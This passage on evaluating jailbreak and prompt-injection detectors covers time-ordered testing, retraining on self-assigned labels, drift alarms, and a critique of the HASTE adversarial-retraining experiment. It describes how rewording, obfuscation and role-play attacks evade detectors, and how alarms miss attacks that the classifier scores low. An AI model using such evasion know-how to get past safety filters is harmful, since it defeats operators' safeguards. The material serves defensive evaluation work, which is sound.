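In a 12-round project, the evaluator might prepare three test sets and use each for four rounds. The evaluator should build all three before the first round, with different seed prompts but a similar mix of attack families and harmless prompts. After a set's four rounds, the operator can add it to the training data. The evaluator should run D0 and the current version on both the outgoing and incoming sets, because a change in score might otherwise only mean that the new set is harder.

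The sealed set works best when an evaluator outside the training team keeps it. The evaluator runs the test only after the team names the version it wants to release and the comparison it wants to make. If the result is disappointing and the team goes back to improve the detector, that set is no longer sealed. A project that expects several releases therefore needs several sealed sets.

Running D0 on the sealed set too helps separate overfitting from a difference in difficulty. Suppose D0 scores 70% on the last rotating set and 66% on the sealed set, while D12 scores 90% and 80%. D0's drop of four points suggests the sealed set is harder. D12 drops by ten, so about six of those points may come from overfitting to the rotating set. With 1,000 independent prompts in each set, the margin of error on that estimate is up to about five points either way. Recht and colleagues found that more accurate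 models lost less accuracy on harder images, so if detectors behave similarly, six points may be too low.

Prompts written before the first round can become outdated even if the evaluator keeps them secret. The newly written set should therefore include recent attack techniques and recent kinds of harmless request, and its writers should not have seen the training data or the earlier test sets. Unlike the fresh adaptive attacks on the final version, these prompts don't target a particular detector, so they allow a fair comparison between D0 and its successors.

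This takes many seed prompts, about 260 to detect the three-point gain in the earlier example. An operator with only 300 seeds should probably keep most of them for a single sealed set and use the tuning portion for routine decisions, because several small sets would each be too imprecise to show whether the detector had improved.

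## Measuring accuracy over calendar time on dated traffic

Test prompts written before the first round go out of date, and Ming and colleagues point out that public benchmarks do too. An operator who has kept dated prompts can measure how a detector copes with later traffic by replaying the past in order:

1. Divide the prompts into periods, such as weeks or months, by the date they arrived.
2. Train the first detector on the earliest period and set its threshold on benign prompts from that period.
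3. Test it on the next period, and record recall and the false-positive rate.
4. Add that period to the training data, retrain, and reset the threshold using only the data so far.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the data run out.
6. Run the first detector, unchanged, on every period.

The retrained detector is always tested on a period's traffic before training on it, so its scores measure accuracy before retraining. The unchanged detector is the comparison. If both detectors' accuracy stays flat, the traffic has probably changed little and retraining wasn't needed. If only the unchanged detector gets worse, retraining has kept up with the drift.

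The threshold has to come from past data because an operator can't tune it on next month's traffic. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) measured how many simulated network intrusions a system could find with at most ten false alarms a day. Finding the exact threshold for that limit requires the labels of the test data, so Canale also repeated the comparison with thresholds fixed beforehand on other simulated data.

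### Rules for a test in time order

Malware researchers ran into this problem years before jailbreaks existed. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, set out three rules:

- Every training example must be older than every test example.
- Within each test period, the malicious and benign examples must come from the same dates.
- The share of malicious examples in the test must be close to their share in real use.

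They tested two published detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. The table gives F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| How the researchers split the apps | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| At random, ignoring dates | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training on newer apps, testing on older ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malicious and benign apps from different dates | 0.77 | 0.65 |
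| In time order, following all three rules | 0.58 | 0.32 |

A random split puts samples from almost every malware family in the training data, including families that would not yet have existed when the detector was trained. A separate error arises when the malware and the benign apps come from different periods, because a detector can learn to tell old apps from new ones. The same could happen with prompts if the attacks date from 2023 and the benign prompts from 2026, since the two groups would mention different events and AI models.

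The third rule matters because F1, like accuracy, depends on the share of malicious samples in the test set. One version of MaMaDroid had an F1 of 0.30 when 10% of the test apps were malicious and 0.96 when 90% were. Attacks on a chatbot are usually so rare that a test set with a realistic share would contain very few of them. An evaluator can include more attacks and report recall and the false-positive rate instead of F1.

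Periods should be short enough to show a trend but long enough for each to give a reliable figure. Pendlebury and colleagues used months, nearly all of which had at least 1,000 apps. For a prompt detector, the number of attacks usually limits how short the periods can be.

### The area under the curve

To compare detectors over a whole test, Pendlebury and colleagues average the curve into one number, the area under time. If f1 to fN are the scores in N consecutive periods, it is

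[(f1 + f2)/2 + (f2 + f3)/2 + … + (f(N−1) + fN)/2] / (N − 1).

Suppose two detectors have these monthly recalls (the numbers are invented):

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 | Area under time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 95% | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 0.79 |
| Retrained monthly | 95% | 94% | 93% | 94% | 92% | 0.94 |

For the first detector, the averages of neighbouring months are 92.5%, 85%, 75% and 65%, and their mean is 79.4%.

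A detector with a steady recall of 79.4% would have the same area, but by month 5 most operators would prefer it to one whose recall has fallen to 60% and is still falling. The formula also gives the first and last periods half the weight of the others, although the last period is the best guide to the detector's current performance. A report should therefore give the monthly figures alongside the area.

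The area is most useful when two curves cross. A third malware detector, based on deep learning, had an area of 0.64 over two years, compared with 0.58 for DREBIN. DREBIN did better for the first few months, so a test covering only those months would have favoured it.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

Piet and colleagues ran this kind of test on a dataset of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts dated from February to December 2023.

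About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from 76 templates on JailbreakChat, a website where people shared jailbreaks and voted on them. The researchers estimated each template's popularity from 188 archived copies of the site and drew ten jailbreaks for each day. Half the draws favoured templates with the most votes, to imitate novices, and half favoured those gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users. The other 900 come from online forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the researchers checked them by hand. The benign prompts come from WildChat and cover the same months. Nearly every jailbreak carries a different harmful request, so a detector can't do well by memorising requests.

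The detector was a language model with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on data from the first month. Without retraining, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. The researchers compared it with two versions that were retrained every week, one on human labels for all the prompts so far and the other on labels the detector itself had assigned.

| | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate | Recall at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
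|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

At the stricter threshold, retraining cut the miss rate from 4.2% to 0.3%. If the nine test months contain about 3,500 jailbreaks, misses fell from roughly 150 to 10. The researchers repeated this comparison ten times with different random seeds. Recall was uncertain by about two percentage points either way for the unchanged detector and by less than 0.1 for the retrained versions.

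The monthly figures are less precise. Each miss rate covers a 28-day window with about 360 jailbreaks, so the rise from 0.2% to 5.5% means an increase from about one miss to about 20. One popular template that the detector failed to recognise could account for most of those 20 misses. The stricter false-positive rate also depends on few prompts, because 0.1% of 19,650 is about 20.

Retraining monthly worked as well as retraining weekly in the final month of data, with 99.7% recall compared with 94.5% for the unchanged detector. That won't hold for every kind of drift. *DRIFT* (2026) tested detectors of web addresses generated by malicious software and found that yearly retraining helped only briefly, because even detectors trained on recent data got much worse within a year or two.

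### Retraining on the detector's own labels

The equal results for the two retrained versions are the study's most useful finding for operators, because human labels are expensive. Each week, the current detector labels the new prompts, and the next version trains on those labels as if they were correct. This can work when attacks change gradually. If the detector already recognises a slightly altered jailbreak, training on it helps the next version recognise a further alteration.

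Retraining a detector on its own labels stops working when the detector makes too many mistakes at the start. Piet and colleagues repeated the experiment starting with one week of human-labelled data instead of a month. The retrained detector could no longer reach a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so the table uses higher rates.

| Starting from one week of human labels | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 0.3% false positives |
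|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 98.0% | 95.5% |
| Own labels, weekly | 97.5% | 97.3% |
| Own labels, monthly | 96.7% | 95.6% |
| Own labels, every two months | 96.3% | 95.5% |
| Human labels, weekly | 99.8% | 99.8% |

At a 1% false-positive rate, retraining the detector on its own labels made it slightly worse than not retraining it, and longer gaps between retrainings made it worse still. At 0.3%, weekly retraining helped, but retraining every two months did not. These are single runs, so differences of about a point could be due to chance, but the gap between the detector's own labels and human labels is consistent. Smaller models also had trouble with their own labels. With a month of starting data, a detector about a third of the size reached 99.7% recall at a 1% false-positive rate with human labels and 94.6% with its own.

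Malware researchers call this problem self-poisoning. *ADAPT* (2025) describes how a detector's labels become less reliable as the data drift, and how training on wrong labels reinforces the errors. If the detector passes an attack, that attack enters the next training set labeled as a benign prompt, and the next version learns to pass it too.

The choice of prompts for retraining also matters. When Piet and colleagues saved computing time by retraining on only the half of the prompts that the detector was least sure about, recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 99.8% to 97.8%, about the same as never retraining. When people supply the labels, however, the uncertain examples are the best to choose. Pendlebury and colleagues found that labelling the most uncertain 1% of apps each month, 709 apps over two years, raised DREBIN's area under time from 0.58 to 0.71. Labelling 5% raised it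 to 0.78, and labelling all 71,988 raised it only to 0.82. An operator with a small labelling budget should therefore have people label the uncertain prompts and let the detector label the ones it is confident about. *MORPH* (2024) combines human and automatic labels in this way for malware.

The test needs human labels even if training uses none, for the same reason that one judge should not label both the training and test prompts.

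### How far the 99.7% extends

Ten months of successful retraining on jailbreaks written by people gave the detector almost no protection against the two kinds of machine-generated attack mentioned earlier, which do not appear in the dataset. Of the prompts that drew a harmful reply, it caught 14% for one kind and 10% for the other.

Repetition explains part of the contrast. The 3,000 samples come from 76 templates, so each template appears an average of about 40 times, and later weeks mostly repeat earlier attacks with new harmful requests. A detector that missed the first prompt from every template but caught the rest would still have 97.5% recall on those samples. The actual figure is higher, so the detector probably caught some templates the first time they appeared, though many may have been in its first month of training data. Anyone with the dataset could measure how well the detector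 handles new templates by calculating recall separately for each template's first week.

The pace of the drift is also partly an assumption, because the dates of those 3,000 samples come from a vote-based model of how people choose jailbreaks, not from records of use. Training a classifier on its own labels works only if attacks change slowly enough, so an operator should measure the pace in its own traffic before relying on this result.

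Finally, the study leaves out adaptive attackers, and retraining to keep up with drift may do little against them. In *REPLICANT* (2026), retraining malware detectors on newly labelled natural samples raised their score on ordinary data from 26.7 to 49.8, but the success rate of attack programs with full access to the detector fell only from 99.9% to 98.2%.

### Attacks that nobody noticed

Real logs rarely come with true labels. An operator learns about an attack when the detector flags it or someone notices it afterwards, and may never learn about most missed attacks. Suppose a month of traffic contains 1,000 attacks, the detector catches 900, and investigators find 20 of the 100 misses. The measured miss rate is 20 out of 920, or 2.2%, although the true rate is 10%.

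Unnoticed attacks also distort the false-positive rate. Piet and colleagues expected WildChat to contain some jailbreaks, so they generated a reply to each prompt, ran the replies through a moderation tool and read the 1,200 prompts whose replies it flagged. They found 54 jailbreaks. If they had left those labelled as benign, a detector that flagged all 54 would have had a measured false-positive rate of at least 0.27%, above the 0.1% target. The benign set may still contain jailbreaks whose replies the tool did not flag.

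The most direct remedy is for people to read a random sample of the prompts that the detector passed, but missed attacks are so rare that the sample must be large. If a million passed prompts contain 100 missed attacks, a sample of 10,000 will contain about one. Reading more of the prompts that scored just below the threshold is more efficient, as long as the evaluator scales up the results from each score range separately.

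Suppose 80 of the 100 misses are among the 10,000 passed prompts with the highest scores. A sample of 2,000 from that group would contain about 16 attacks, which gives the right estimate of 80. A sample of 2,000 from the other 990,000 would probably contain none, but finding none would be consistent with a rate of up to 0.15%, or nearly 1,500 attacks. If the detector caught 900 attacks, its recall could be from about 37% to 92%. The audit gives a good estimate of missed attacks that score near the threshold, but it can't rule out a large number that the detector confidently labels benign.

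The operator can also send known attacks through the live system, among ordinary traffic, and count how many the detector flags. Canale describes a similar approach in network security, where continuous validation by simulated attacks is replacing periodic audits. Because the operator knows every planted attack, they can count every miss, and the test covers the whole deployed system, including its current threshold. But the test measures recall only on the kinds of attack the operator thought to plant. Planting attacks among the prompts that auditors read also shows how many attacks the auditors overlook. The operator has to keep planted prompts out of the training data.

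A third method looks for attacks by their effects instead of their wording. Piet and colleagues built a monitor that works in three steps:

1. It selects prompts that drew a harmful reply.
2. A language model separates the harmful request from the rest of the prompt.
3. The monitor puts ten other harmful requests in its place, each of a different kind, and labels the prompt a jailbreak if the replies contain at least five kinds of harm.

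At a 1% false-positive rate, this caught 95.9% of the dataset's jailbreaks that drew a harmful reply, fewer than the retrained detector. But among prompts from the two automated methods that drew a harmful reply, it caught 79% and 51%, compared with the detector's 14% and 10%. It also caught three quarters of the prompts that drew a harmful reply and that the detector missed. It misses jailbreaks written for a single request, because they don't work with the other ten requests.

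An evaluator can use such a monitor to estimate the detector's recall. If a person confirms 500 attacks among the monitor's flags and the detector also flagged 450 of them, the detector's recall on that sample is 90%. The estimate will be too high if the two methods tend to find the same attacks. When attacks are rare, a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate will flag mostly harmless traffic, so the human check is essential.

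### Late labels and changing users

Labels often arrive long after the prompts. Pendlebury and colleagues ended their dataset in December 2016 partly because antivirus programs' verdicts on an app take about a year to settle. Missed jailbreaks may likewise go unnoticed until someone publishes the technique or reports the harm.

Late labels make recent months look better than older ones. Suppose the detector catches 900 of 1,000 attacks every month, and by December investigators have found 90 of January's misses but only 20 of December's. The measured miss rate falls from 9.1% in January to 2.2% in December, although the detector has not improved. An evaluator can avoid this by scoring every month after the same delay, for example using only the labels known three months after each month ended, but the most recent months cannot be scored until that delay has passed.

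If human labels take four weeks to arrive, a replay that retrains each week on the previous week's labels uses information the operator would not have had. The human-labelled results in both studies assume complete labelling without delay. Pendlebury and colleagues call their results an ideal upper bound and cite an estimate that an average company could label 80 apps a day. People can judge most prompts faster than apps, but few operators could label everything they receive.

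Changes in who uses the service can also affect the results. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary conversations and 1% of programming requests. If programming grows from 10% to 50% of benign traffic, the overall false-positive rate rises from 0.19% to 0.55%, even though the rate within each group stays the same. Reporting each group separately or giving the groups fixed weights removes this effect, as it does for a changing mix of attack categories.

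Fixed weights don't help when a new kind of user arrives. One of Canale's malware detectors flagged 0.09% of benign programs built with software tools in its training data, but 29.9% of those built with a set of tools missing from that data. A business that opens its chatbot to a new country or profession could see a similar jump in false positives, so it should label a sample of the new users' prompts before comparing the new months with the old.

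### Drift alarms

Labels arrive late, so operators would like a warning that doesn't depend on them. A drift alarm provides one by comparing the detector's recent scores with those from an earlier reference period. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested an alarm that keeps the latest 100 or 200 scores. It goes off when the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the recent and reference scores exceeds a limit set on harmless traffic.

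Leong ran 800 simulations with four classifiers and five kinds of change. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 changed ones, most of them harmful. In 86.8% of the runs, the alarm went off after the change and did not go off on a separate harmless stream. With the shorter window, the alarm took about 40 prompts on average to go off. Every changed stream eventually set off the alarm, so the remaining runs failed because of false alarms.

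These runs tested whether the alarm detected a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. A detector that correctly flagged every harmful prompt would also have set off the alarm, because its scores would have jumped. The change was also far more abrupt than most real drift.

The alarm usually missed the attacks that matter most, those that fool the classifier. Leong tested it on 22 attack prompts that had fooled one of the classifiers. It missed them in 38 of 40 runs because the classifier gave most of them the same low scores as harmless prompts. An alarm based on a classifier's own scores can't detect attacks that the classifier scores as low as harmless prompts.

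Small changes were hard to detect as well. In a simulation where changed prompts arrived at a steady rate, the alarm detected them 80% of the time only when they made up at least 20% of the stream. Two methods that add up evidence over a longer period could detect a share of 4% after about 930 prompts, but one of them gave contradictory false-alarm rates in two runs on mixed harmless traffic. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, a tenfold increase would bring the share to only 1%.

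Ordinary variety in traffic can also set off the alarm. The false-alarm rate was 4.3% on uniform harmless traffic and 23.4% on a mixture that included code, creative writing and longer conversations. Resetting the limit using representative traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. An operator should therefore set the limit using its own recent traffic and reset it when its users change.

Comparing the classifier with a second one can expose some attacks that it confidently labels safe. Of 49 attack prompts that got past the targeted classifier, 37 produced an unusually large disagreement between it and Llama Guard, which the attacks did not target. An attacker who can study both classifiers may be able to fool them both.

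Most drift alarms go off when attackers switch from one familiar technique to another, even if the detector handles both well. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to avoid this. It uses the protected model's internal activity to compare incoming attack prompts with each known source of attacks. It averages the evidence over the last ten prompts and goes off only if even the best-matching source fits poorly three times in a row. This method detected 45.8% of unseen sources, and a version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 64.8%. Adding the two versions to two existing defences raised the interception rate for jailbreaks that had originally succeeded by 7 to 10 percentage points.

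Even the better version missed about a third of the new sources, so the lack of an alarm is weak evidence that recall hasn't dropped. If the alarm does go off, it is worth having people label a sample of that week's prompts right away, including some the detector passed, and running both the current detector and the unchanged one on that sample.

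## Reading a published accuracy curve: the HASTE experiment

HASTE is a program from the security company Palo Alto Networks. It writes attack prompts, finds the ones that a detector misses, and uses them to write more attacks and to retrain the detector. Chen and colleagues published their experiment with it in January 2026. (An unrelated system for protecting AI agents, *HASTE* (2026), came out under the same name in October.)

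The paper's main results are two sets of accuracy figures. In the hardest setting, accuracy falls from 95.91% to 31.76% over ten rounds. Elsewhere, it rises from 82.12% to about 93–94%. The two sets come from different versions of the detector and different test sets, so joining them on one chart would give the false impression that a single detector's accuracy collapsed and then recovered.

### The design

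The team collected about 4,500 attack prompts, removed duplicates and set 1,000 aside before generating anything. The other 3,500 served as seeds. In each round, GPT-4o wrote new prompts based on existing ones, a judge model scored how harmful the replies to those prompts were, and a published detector from Protect AI labelled the prompts.

The settings differed in the source material for each new round and in whether a program then altered the prompts. The material was seeds only, the previous round's missed attacks only, or a mix of three seeds to every two missed attacks. Some settings had no alteration, some had rewording, and some combined changes to wording, surface form and format. Settings that altered the attacks also altered the benign prompts.

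For training, the team matched the attacks with an equal number of benign prompts from a separate collection of about 40,000. They retrained the detector at rounds 5 and 10 and tested both retrained versions on the held-out set. They call the result "temporal accuracy" in the methods section but "HASTE-optimized" accuracy in the results, and the first name does not appear in the tables.

Setting the test prompts aside before writing any variants is the best feature of the design, because it helps keep test data out of training. When Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) let 20% of the test data leak into training for a program that finds software vulnerabilities, the program's F1 score rose by 8 to 11 points out of 100 (*Chasing Shadows*).

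### The falling curve

Five of the nine settings show the pattern. The figures are accuracy in percent on prompts from the loop.

| Starting prompts | Alteration | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds only | None | 95.91 | 95.68 | 95.61 | 93.49 |
| Seeds only | Rewording | 95.91 | 67.44 | 65.87 | 66.16 |
| Balanced | None | 95.91 | 81.62 | 83.24 | 83.54 |
| Misses only | None | 95.91 | 58.60 | 56.86 | 55.21 |
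| Misses only | Rewording | 95.91 | 37.00 | 32.91 | 31.76 |

Every figure in the table is for the original detector. The definition of "iteration accuracy" in the methods section could easily be read as the accuracy of the latest version in each round, but the results section makes clear that Chen and colleagues used the original version throughout. The table therefore measures how hard the prompts are for a fixed detector and contains no evidence about whether retraining worked.

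In the hardest setting, accuracy falls by 64 points, but 59 of those are lost in the first round, when the program switches to missed attacks and starts rewording them, so the curve also doesn't show attacks growing steadily stronger. The balanced setting behaves almost exactly like a blend of two others. Its measured accuracy was 81.62%, and a weighted average of three parts seeds-only (95.68%) and two parts misses-only (58.60%) gives 80.8%. Accuracy depends mostly on how the prompts are put together and very little on how many rounds the program has run. Chen and colleagues similarly conclude that ten rounds were unnecessary.

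The later rounds may also look smoother than they were. For the seeds-only setting with rewording, the paper gives 95% confidence intervals of 62.57–67.94% at round 2 and 64.17–67.57% at round 5. By the usual formula, those widths correspond to about 1,200 and 3,000 prompts, so the test set seems to have grown in proportion to the number of rounds. This would happen if each point covered all the rounds so far, which would make the curve a running average. In that case, the gentle decline in the table's first row, from 95.61% to 93.49%, would reflect a sudden drop in round 6, from about 95.6% in each earlier round to about 91.4% in each later one.

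### Whether the falling curve includes benign prompts

In the abstract, Chen and colleagues describe the fall as a reduction of about 64% in "malicious prompt detection". (It is 64 percentage points, or 67% of the starting figure.) If the 31.76% measures detection of malicious prompts, it is a recall. But they also say that half of the benchmarking data is benign, and they label the figures in their tables as accuracy.

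On a test where half the prompts are benign, accuracy is the average of recall and the share of benign prompts passed. An accuracy of 31.76% would mean that those two figures add up to about 63.5%, so recall could be anything from zero to 63.5%, and at least 36.5% of the benign prompts would have been wrongly flagged.

The other results give conflicting evidence about whether the reported accuracy is recall. The starting accuracy of 95.91% looks like recall, because the original detector caught between 92.8% and 97.6% of each category of held-out attack but correctly passed only 70.4% of held-out benign prompts. On a test set of similar prompts, half of them benign, the starting accuracy would have been near 82%.

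On the other hand, alteration alone lowered accuracy in the loop by more than 20 points but had no such effect on held-out attacks. When the team applied all three alterations to the held-out set, the original detector still caught 92.1% to 98.4% of the attacks in each category, but its accuracy on benign prompts fell from 70.4% to 27.6%. If the loop's test data included altered benign prompts, much of the apparent evasion could have been false alarms.

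This ambiguity matters most for the settings that used only alteration. Starting from missed attacks lowered accuracy even without alteration, so those attacks probably did get past the detector more often. We can't tell how much more often without separate figures for attacks and benign prompts.

The labels are also uncertain. In the first round of the seeds-only setting, the judge gave its lowest score to 65% of the generated prompts, either because the prompt was harmless or because GPT-4o refused it. One passage in the paper sets the cut-off at 2 on the ten-point scale, which would exclude these prompts, but another sets it at 1 to keep the full range. If the experiment kept them, its attacks may include prompts that lost their harmful purpose when GPT-4o rewrote them. A detector that correctly passed such a prompt would have been marked as missing an attack, and the misses-only settings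 would then have used that prompt to generate more.

### The rise on the held-out set

The original detector scored 82.12% on the held-out set. Each cell below gives the accuracy of the detector retrained at round 5, then the accuracy of the one retrained at round 10.

| Starting prompts | No alteration | Rewording | All three alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds only | 81.06, 92.80 | 93.94, 94.14 | 92.22, 93.13 |
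| Balanced | 92.82, 93.74 | 93.94, 93.84 | 93.74, 94.44 |
| Misses only | 93.62, 93.96 | 93.23, 94.24 | 92.93, 93.03 |

These are the figures to use for judging the retraining, because every version faced the same prompts and none had trained on them. A gain of 11 or 12 points is far too large to be chance. The next thing to find out is which prompts the detector got better at, and the paper's breakdown by category makes that possible. For the balanced setting without alteration, the version retrained at round 5 compares with the original as follows:

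| Share labelled correctly | Original detector | Retrained detector | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign prompts | 70.4% | 90.3% | +19.9 |
| Obfuscation attacks | 92.8% | 99.0% | +6.2 |
| Objective manipulation | 95.3% | 96.6% | +1.3 |
| Other attacks | 94.5% | 95.3% | +0.8 |
| Role play | 97.6% | 98.0% | +0.4 |

Chen and colleagues don't report how many benign prompts the held-out set contained, but the original detector's scores imply a share between 48% and 57%. It scored 70.4% on benign prompts, 92.8–97.6% on attacks, and 82.12% overall. If half the prompts were benign, the improvement on them added about 10 of the 10.7 points gained overall in this setting, so nearly all of the gain came from fewer false alarms.

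Retraining still improved the detector, lowering its false-positive rate from 29.6% to 9.7% while raising recall in all four attack categories. Raising the original detector's threshold could have reduced false alarms, but it could not have caught more attacks, so the retrained detector is better at telling attacks from harmless prompts in this test set.

The paper's title suggests a different improvement, though. "Hardening" a defence usually means making it harder to get past, and this detector already caught most of the held-out attacks. Its main weakness was false alarms, a fault that others had found in this line of detectors. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) wrote 339 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, such as "ignore", and tested several published detectors on them. The second version of Protect AI's detector let through fewer than 60%. Li and Liu's remedy included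 adding 1,000 generated benign prompts to the training data. HASTE also added many benign prompts at each retraining, but it had no comparison version trained on those prompts and ordinary attacks, so readers can't tell how much the adversarial samples contributed.

The size of the gain also depends on which benign prompts the team tested. Protect AI reports in the model card for *deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* that the original detector had 94.8% accuracy, 90.9% precision and 99.6% recall on 20,000 prompts from datasets it had not trained on. Those figures imply a false-positive rate of about 10%, a third of the rate in HASTE, so the benign prompts in HASTE's held-out set were evidently much harder for it. Chen and colleagues don't say where these prompts came from. If they came from the same collection as the benign training prompts, the retrained detector may partly have learned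 to recognize that collection, much as Shire and Kim's detector improved mainly on prompts like those added to its training data.

A false-positive rate of 9.7% would be too high for most services. If one in 1,000 prompts were an attack, only about 1% of the retrained detector's flags would be correct. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) notes that operators have to run detectors at very low false-positive rates, which reduces the number of attacks they catch. HASTE's results do not include recall at a low, fixed false-positive rate, so they can't show how the two versions would compare under those conditions.

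### Lower recall on altered attacks

The results on the altered held-out set look even better at first. With the same balanced setting and all three alterations applied to every test prompt, the figures were:

| Share labelled correctly | Original detector | Retrained detector | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign prompts | 27.6% | 90.3% | +62.7 |
| Obfuscation attacks | 94.8% | 90.7% | −4.1 |
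| Objective manipulation | 97.3% | 91.3% | −6.0 |
| Other attacks | 92.1% | 81.9% | −10.2 |
| Role play | 98.4% | 88.2% | −10.2 |

If half the prompts are benign and the four attack categories have equal weight, accuracy rises from about 62% to 89%. Over the same retraining, the average miss rate rises from 4.4% to 12.0%, so nearly three times as many altered attacks get through. A report that gave only the accuracy would show a 27-point improvement and omit the increase in missed attacks.

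The original detector's high recall meant little because it also flagged 72.4% of altered benign prompts. It seems to have treated altered text as suspicious regardless of content. The retrained version almost certainly distinguishes malicious prompts from benign ones better, and many operators would prefer it. But recall and false positives both fell, so part of the change could be a shift in the detector's scores. Only a comparison at equal false-positive rates would separate that shift from a better ability to distinguish the prompts.

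In the text, Chen and colleagues discuss the improvement on benign samples but not the lower recall, which is plain in their table. They deserve credit for publishing the breakdown, because the totals alone would not have shown readers the source of the gain or the lower recall.

### Two pairs of rows that cannot both be right

Some of the category results contain an error. On the unaltered held-out set, the balanced settings with no alterations and with all three have identical figures for benign prompts and every attack category, but their total scores at round 5 differ (92.82% and 93.74%). The misses-only settings with no alterations and with all three also have identical category figures but different totals (93.62% and 92.93%).

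Two detectors with the same accuracy in every category of the same test must have the same total. Rounding could account for a difference of about 0.1 points but not 0.7 or 0.9. So either at least one row in each pair is wrong, or the totals and the category figures come from different tests.

For the balanced pair, the row seems to belong with the total for the setting with all three alterations. Giving benign prompts half the weight, and the four attack categories equal shares of the rest, produces 93.8%, which is close to that total. If the row does belong there, the full gain is 11.6 points instead of 10.7, and about 10 of those points still come from benign prompts. The error therefore doesn't change the conclusion about false alarms, but it does make finer comparisons between settings unreliable.

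### Half the training cycles

Chen and colleagues claim that retraining on missed attacks needs at least 50% fewer rounds than their baseline strategies. The evidence is that the seeds-only setting without alteration scored 81.06% at round 5 and 92.80% at round 10, while every setting that used missed attacks had reached at least 92.8% by round 5.

With only two checkpoints, we can't tell when any setting reached its final level. The seeds-only version might have reached it in round 6, and the others in round 1 or round 4. The paper also states that naive generation takes at least five times as many rounds. That is true only if the other settings succeeded within a round or two, which Chen and colleagues consider likely but did not test.

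Two other seeds-only settings, which don't use missed attacks, undermine the claim further. At round 5, the detector scored 93.94% with rewording, equal to the best result of any setting at that round, and 92.22% with all three alterations. Altering the prompts produced about the same early gain as collecting missed attacks, so the halving doesn't depend on what is distinctive about HASTE. The altered settings may also have had more training data, because the alterations add variants to the originals.

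The claim therefore depends mainly on one low score. In that version, accuracy on benign prompts fell by 6.9 points while recall rose in three of the four attack categories, which could result from a change in the scores the detector assigns to prompts. Chen and colleagues report one result per setting and no repeated training. Shire and Kim's five versions of a single detector, described earlier, had very different best thresholds, so one unlucky training run could produce a low score like this one.

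By round 10, the nine settings have similar accuracy, between 92.80% and 94.44%. Most of the published scores are exact fractions of 990, which suggests that the test had about 990 prompts, though that is hard to reconcile with 1,000 held-out attacks plus benign prompts. If the test did have about 990 prompts, the best and worst settings differ by about 16. Before any correction for comparing nine settings, that difference would be significant under McNemar's test only if the two detectors disagreed on fewer than about 67 prompts.

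### More durable robustness

Chen and colleagues' other large claim is that training on harder attacks produced "a more durable robustness". They base this on the detector's accuracy, which recovered to 93.96% after retraining even though the attacks had driven it down to 31%.

The 93.96% and 31.76% figures come from different settings. In the misses-only setting without alteration, accuracy in the loop fell to 55.21%, and the retrained detector scored 93.96%. In the setting with rewording, accuracy fell to 31.76%, and the retrained detector scored 94.24%. Neither pair of figures shows a recovery, because the low figures are the original detector's accuracy on generated prompts, while the high ones are the retrained detectors' accuracy on the held-out set, where the original had scored 82.12%.

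Support for the claim would have to come from comparing detectors trained on harder attacks with detectors trained on easier ones. With rewording, the original detector correctly classified 31.76% of the prompts from the misses-only setting and 66.16% of those from the seeds-only setting. After ten rounds, the retrained detectors scored 94.24% and 94.14% respectively, a difference of one prompt, so training on harder attacks made no visible difference on this test.

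Chen and colleagues acknowledge the near-tie and suggest that current benchmarks may not be sensitive enough to show the deeper robustness. That is possible, because the original detector already caught about 95% of the held-out attacks, which leaves little room for improvement in recall. It is equally possible that the detector learned nothing extra from the harder attacks.

The saved prompts could help decide between these explanations. The team could test each retrained detector on attacks generated in the other settings, scoring separately any that share a seed with its training data. A cross-round table would add the retrained versions' results on each round's attacks. Neither would establish durability, which means still detecting new attacks aimed at the retrained detector, because the attacks in every round targeted the original detector. The paper reports no new attacks against either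 retrained version.

### What a report on retraining should state

Faults like these are common. Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 papers on language models and security and found at least one of nine methodological problems in every paper. The papers discussed only 15.7% of these problems. The most common was failing to identify the exact model. A different version can change a result a great deal. For example, the recall of a hate-speech detector built on GPT-4 fell from 82% to 41% between two versions of the model. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to write attacks, answer them and label their categories, but don't give its version.

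Official guidance covers part of what a report on retraining needs. ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators state the purpose, methods, model settings, uncertainty and any conflicts of interest, and that they withhold details that would help attackers. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends involving third parties, repeating the assessment regularly, and stating the safeguard's requirements before gathering evidence. The international AAIMES Network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) excludes adversarial testing of safeguards. The list below is specific to repeated attack and retraining.

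| What to state | The reason, from HASTE |
|---|---|
| The detector version behind every figure | The falling curve describes the original detector in all ten rounds |
| When the test prompts were set aside, and from what | A strength: the team held out 1,000 attacks before generating any variants |
| The number of attacks, benign prompts and seeds in each test, and the source of the benign prompts | Readers have to infer the benign share, and the source is unknown |
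| Recall and the false-positive rate separately, with the threshold | The 31.76% may or may not be a recall, and most of the later gain came from benign prompts |
| Recall at a false-positive rate the operator could accept | The retrained detector still flagged 9.7% of benign prompts |
| Results by attack category, with and without alteration | A strength: this breakdown exposed the lower recall on altered attacks |
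| Each round's result by itself | The curve appears to be a running average |
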